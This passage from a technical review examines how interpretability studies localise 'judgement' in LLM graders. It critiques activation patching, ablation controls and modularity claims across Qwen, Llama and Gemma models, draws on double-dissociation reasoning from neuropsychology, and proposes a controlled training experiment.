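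Now we patch only along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The good text has a coordinate of 0.6 along it and the bad text has −0.6, so the patch adds 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96) to the bad text's output. This raises the second number from 0 to 0.96, which raises the rating. The direction separates good texts from bad ones and controls the rating, even though the head normally has no influence on the rating of either text.

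A method that trains a direction to change the output, such as the Boundless DAS that Feldhus and colleagues use, could find a direction like this. Comparing it with random rotations doesn't rule this out, because a random direction rarely combines the two numbers in the right way. Patching the head's whole output as well would help. If the single direction has a much larger effect than the whole output, the extra effect may come from an unused pathway. Researchers can also check whether the patched activation falls within the range that normal texts produce.

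Ahmad and colleagues note that the significance of the problem is disputed. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. A model may well spread one concept over several numbers, including some that later layers ignore. In that case, an explanation isn't false just because the trained direction has an ignored part. The example is misleading because the second number never varies on these texts, which researchers can test.

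### The best place to edit

The layer with the largest ablation effect may not be the best one to edit. For stored facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that locating a fact by intervention did not help in choosing which MLP layer to edit to change that fact.

Redundancy could cause such a mismatch. If an engineer edits layer A in the earlier example so that it no longer signals good grammar, layer B still does, and the rating stays at 4.

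The next layer can also undo an edit. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. Along some directions, the response was close to −1 times the change, so if an edit adds 1 unit, the next layer subtracts about 1 unit and almost nothing remains. Along others, it was about 0.5 times the change, which turns 1 unit into about 1.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, responses along the strongest directions in a layer's output clustered around these two values whenever the next layer was correcting that output.

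The correction began to weaken when they amplified the previous layer's output to more than twice its normal size. They suggest this may be why steering often needs such large changes, though they didn't test the explanation directly. In one earlier study, steering needed changes of up to ten times the highest value a feature normally reaches.

A successful edit is equally weak evidence of where the model formed its judgement, especially when the edit is near the output, as Liga and Yu's was. The direct way to repair a grader is to try the same edit at several layers and compare the ratings on new texts and any damage to other abilities.

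### What a controlled ablation establishes

Suppose researchers take a few hundred pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and, for each pair, replace the output of MLP layer 20 with the midpoint of its outputs for the two sentences. The median gap between the ratings falls by 40 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent when they do the same to other MLP layers at similar depths. The model still assigns nearly all the probability to the five rating digits, and the result holds on new sentences. The researchers can then say that the ratings depended on layer 20 for these sentences and under this replacement.

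## What it takes to show that judgement is a separate module

Feldhus and colleagues describe the Latent Evaluator as modular in all of their five models except Gemma-3-12B. This could be a structural claim (judgement and other tasks use different components), a functional claim (removing certain components harms judgement and spares other tasks), or a computational claim (those components compute one identifiable thing, such as how good a text is). Evidence for one doesn't establish the other two.

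An MLP layer might only signal that a number comes next. Removing it would ruin ratings from 1 to 5 but not affect true-or-false answers, so the functional claim would hold even though the layer evaluates nothing. Another component might compute a single thing, such as whether two statements agree, which the model needs both to grade summaries and to check claims against stored facts. Removing it would harm both tasks, so the computational claim would hold but the functional one would fail. Even if judgement and recall used entirely different components, zeroing a layer used for judgement could still impair recall by disrupting later layers.

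### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have also had to infer separate modules from the effects of damage. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who could hardly speak but seemed to understand what others said. When damage harms one ability and spares another, as it did here, the result is called a single dissociation. It is weak evidence for a speech module, because speaking may be harder than understanding and so suffer first from any damage.

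The same thing can happen when a model is less certain about one task than the other, as in the earlier comparison of moral and plain A/B choices.

In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with the reverse pattern, who spoke fluently but understood little. The two patterns form a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, because speaking can't be both harder and easier than understanding.

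Even a double dissociation doesn't require modules. David Plaut made this point in 1995 with a small neural network that read words through their meaning. Damage in one place mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage in another mostly impaired its reading of concrete ones, but the network had no separate part for either kind of word.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Component A adds 3 units to a judgement signal and 1 to a recall signal, while component B adds 1 to the judgement signal and 3 to the recall signal. The model answers correctly on either task if the signal for that task is at least 2.

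| | Judgement signal | Recall signal |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 4 |
| A removed | 1 | 3 |
| B removed | 3 | 1 |

Removing A ruins accuracy only on judgement, and removing B ruins it only on recall, which is a perfect double dissociation. But both tasks use both components, so judgement is not a separate module. Removing A also lowers the recall signal from 4 to 3, which shows that recall uses A.

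### The four measurements for judgement and recall

A double dissociation between judgement and recall requires four measurements on the same model with the same kind of ablation. The table shows which of them researchers have made.

| Removed | Judgement measured | Factual recall measured |
|---|---|---|
| Judge components | Feldhus and colleagues resampled edges in four models; Vasava and Jiang zeroed single heads in two graders | Feldhus and colleagues zeroed heads and MLP layers in five models |
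| Recall components | Not tested by either team | Not tested by either team |

Feldhus and colleagues traced recall circuits in two models but didn't remove the circuits. In 2024, Bayazit and colleagues located weights critical to particular knowledge by learning which weights to set to zero. That work is relevant to the bottom right cell, but it concerns individual weights rather than the components of a grader.

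The top row doesn't show a single dissociation either, because its two cells come from different interventions. The test for spared recall is also too weak, because a model can pass it after losing nine tenths of its recall, which would not count as spared memory in a patient. Feldhus and colleagues call a Latent Evaluator "entangled" with a knowledge test only if removing it does more harm than removing random components. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the evaluator cut the share of factual statements that the model completed correctly from 44.7 to 4.7 per cent, but the model still counts as modular because removing random components cut the share to 3.4 per cent.

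After the same removal, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on true-or-false claims was 84 per cent, slightly above its normal 81.5 per cent. Random removal reduced it to 48 per cent, about the level of guessing. This is the study's best evidence that the removal leaves other abilities intact, but it only covers checking claims supplied in the prompt.

The claim that judgement is a structurally separate module has less support in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's circuit for checking claims contains 49 to 64 per cent of the Latent Evaluator's components, depending on the number of training pairs. Its circuit for yes-or-no questions that require combining facts contains 82 to 90 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for random sets. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that answering such questions itself involves evaluation. If so, the Latent Evaluator is more general than a module for grading text.

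### Criteria for a selective effect

Hardy and Padó (2026) applied a stricter test of selectivity to grammar in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences in six models with up to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word and cover 13 grammatical phenomena. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but decompose the residual stream instead of reproducing an MLP layer's output.

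They chose the features that were most active on ungrammatical sentences relative to grammatical ones and set them to zero. They then compared the change in each sentence's log-likelihood with the change from zeroing random features. A detector of bad grammar should meet three criteria:

1. Removing it makes ungrammatical sentences more likely.
2. Removing it leaves the likelihood of grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
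3. Removing it affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

Six models and 13 phenomena give 78 combinations. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| | Met the criterion | Also passed the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 61 | 59 |
| Criterion 2 | 19 | 12 |
| Criterion 3 | 30 | 15 |
| All three in the same layer | 4 | 1 |

Only one combination passed every test, and it was in GPT-2 small. Hardy and Padó also found no feature that worked for all 13 phenomena, and they conclude that models don't cleanly separate grammatical violations from the general likelihood of a sentence.

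However, their third criterion doesn't match its description. The formula compares the two sentences' log-likelihoods after the removal, so it includes any preference the model already had. For agreement between a determiner and its noun in GPT-2 small, the removal raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and of grammatical ones by 0.046. The effect on ungrammatical sentences was four times as large, but this case failed the criterion because the model still preferred the grammatical ones. For restrictions on how questions can be formed, the removal lowered the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.796 and of grammatical ones by 0.735. This case passed, even though removing a detector should have the opposite effect.

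Comparing the changes in likelihood directly gives a more favourable result. At the layers reported for GPT-2 small, the likelihood of ungrammatical sentences rose more or fell less than that of grammatical ones in 12 of the 13 phenomena, compared with the 8 that the formula counts. But the likelihood of grammatical sentences stayed within the allowed change of 0.05 in only three phenomena, so most of these features also have other functions.

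The tests on graders do not include the second criterion. For judgement, that criterion would require recall to stay close to its normal level after the removal, no matter how badly random removal damages recall.

### Separate circuits for grammar and for facts

Feldhus and colleagues cite research on language abilities as a precedent for their division between evaluating and formatting. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested whether models use separate circuits for formal abilities, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and functional ones, such as tracking objects or recalling a capital city. The idea comes from neuroscience, where some researchers argue that one brain network handles language and takes no part in reasoning.

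Hanna and colleagues studied five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. They ranked edges with integrated gradients on 500 examples per task, then kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. They compared circuits in two ways. The first was the overlap in edges:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one circuit

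If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, they have 180 distinct edges between them, so the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. The second measure was cross-task faithfulness, the share of one task's performance that another task's circuit restores.

| Median | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

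Overlap between circuits gives little support to the idea of a grammar module, because two formal tasks share hardly more edges than a formal and a functional one. However, differences in circuit size limit how high the overlap can be. The agreement circuit contains 0.71 per cent of a model's edges on average, and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects contains 3.00 per cent. Even if the colour circuit contained the whole agreement circuit, circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of only 0.24.

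Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, separates the two groups. Grouping tasks by which circuits can perform them puts all the formal tasks in one cluster, and the separation is clearer when circuits are built from whole components or single neurons instead of edges. But a formal task's circuit typically restores only about a tenth of another formal task's performance, so the formal tasks have related circuits rather than a shared module.

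The functional circuits might overlap with the formal ones because all the functional tasks involve reading language. The researchers checked this with arithmetic in symbols and with repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average.

Their most important result for judgement is that every MLP layer appeared in every task's circuit. Most of the edges common to all circuits ran between MLP layers, throughout the depth of the network. Finding an MLP layer in both a rating circuit and a classification circuit is therefore weak evidence that the layer computes a judgement. In three of Feldhus and colleagues' models, the Latent Evaluator they removed consists entirely of MLP layers. Their circuits are much sparser and so don't automatically include every MLP layer, but Feldhus and colleagues should still check how many of the shared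 layers also appear in circuits for unrelated tasks.

Hanna and colleagues also describe how removing neurons can suggest a module that isn't there. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected "language network" neurons whose responses differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and zeroing these neurons harmed the model. But a few neurons in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Selecting by differences in activity tends to pick these neurons, and just rounding their values can severely damage a model. A fair control would zero random neurons with similar activity.

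### Whether modularity depends on architecture

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that modularity depends on architecture and not on scale alone. Their five models come from three families, which differ in training data, later training and depth as well as architecture. They list data, later training, how much of the text attention heads cover, and the position of the rescaling steps as causes still to investigate.

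The size of the removal also differs. The table uses total layer counts from the models' published specifications and shows accuracy on clinical questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam.

| | MLP layers removed | Share | Heads removed | Intact | Latent Evaluator removed | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 of 28 | 32% | 1 | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 25% | 0 | 76 | 47 | 22 |
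| Gemma-3-12B | 4 of 48 | 8% | 3 | 79 | 18 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 of 48 | 4% | 0 | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 of 62 | 5% | 0 | 79 | 82 | 80 |

Random removal already lowers the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so removing the Latent Evaluator could hardly have done more damage. Both models would therefore have counted as modular on this test almost regardless of what their Latent Evaluators did.

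Removing more layers also makes the random control more damaging. Suppose two of the MLP layers outside the Latent Evaluator are needed for every task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the control removes 9 of the 19 other MLP layers and includes at least one of those two 74 per cent of the time. In Gemma-3-12B, it removes 4 of 44 and includes at least one only 18 per cent of the time. The two models could therefore get different labels even if they had the same internal organisation.

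The control for Qwen2.5-14B has a different weakness. Its average of 63 per cent comes from three draws with a standard deviation of 31. Scores of 85, 85 and 19 would give almost the same figures. In that case, a typical random removal would have done no more harm than removing the Latent Evaluator, and the difference would have come from a single draw.

Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B share the same basic design but differ in depth, width and amount of training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture. If judgement is entangled in one and modular in the other, their shared design can't explain the difference.

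The removals also differed between the models, because Gemma-3-12B lost three attention heads along with its MLP layers and Gemma-3-27B lost no heads. Removing those three heads alone lowered Gemma-3-12B's scores by 14 to 18 points on the three MMLU subjects that Feldhus and colleagues tested, while removing three random heads made almost no difference. Removing the original three barely changed the model's accuracy on true-or-false claims or on completing factual statements. The heads may help the model choose from a list of options, in which case the lower MMLU scores are weak evidence that stored knowledge was damaged.

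The contrast between the two models also disappears when they complete factual statements. On this test, removing the Latent Evaluator lowers the score by 13 points more than random removal does in Gemma-3-12B, and by 16 points more in Gemma-3-27B. Feldhus and colleagues report this entanglement in both models but still count the larger one as modular. Both Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B are not classed as entangled on this test, but random removal leaves Qwen2.5-7B at 3 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B at 12, so the result is weak evidence about those two.

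### An experiment that could isolate architecture

Researchers would have to train their own models to isolate the effect of architecture. They could train two versions that differ only in one feature, such as the position of the rescaling steps. Both versions would have the same depth and width, the same training text in the same order, and the same later training. Training about five models of each version from different random starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance. This would be expensive because the models must be large enough to give sensible ratings.

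In each model, the researchers would use the same method to locate judge components and recall components, then remove the same number of heads and the same number of MLP layers from each set. They should remove few enough that removing as many at random leaves most of the model's performance intact. Replacing each component's output with its average over the two inputs in a minimal pair would avoid much of the damage from zeroing. Several dozen random draws of components from similar depths would give a steadier control than three.

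They could then fill all four cells of the table and score each set of components, subtracting the random damage as in the example of moral and plain A/B choices. For the judge components, the score would be

selectivity = (judgement loss − random judgement loss) − (recall loss − random recall loss)

with each loss measured as a percentage of the intact model's logit difference. The score for the recall components swaps the two tasks. The recall loss itself also has to be small, since a high score can hide serious damage to both tasks.

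If the scores differ clearly more between the two versions than among models of the same version, the architectural feature affects modularity. Repeating the experiment with one architecture and two sets of training text would show whether data matters more.
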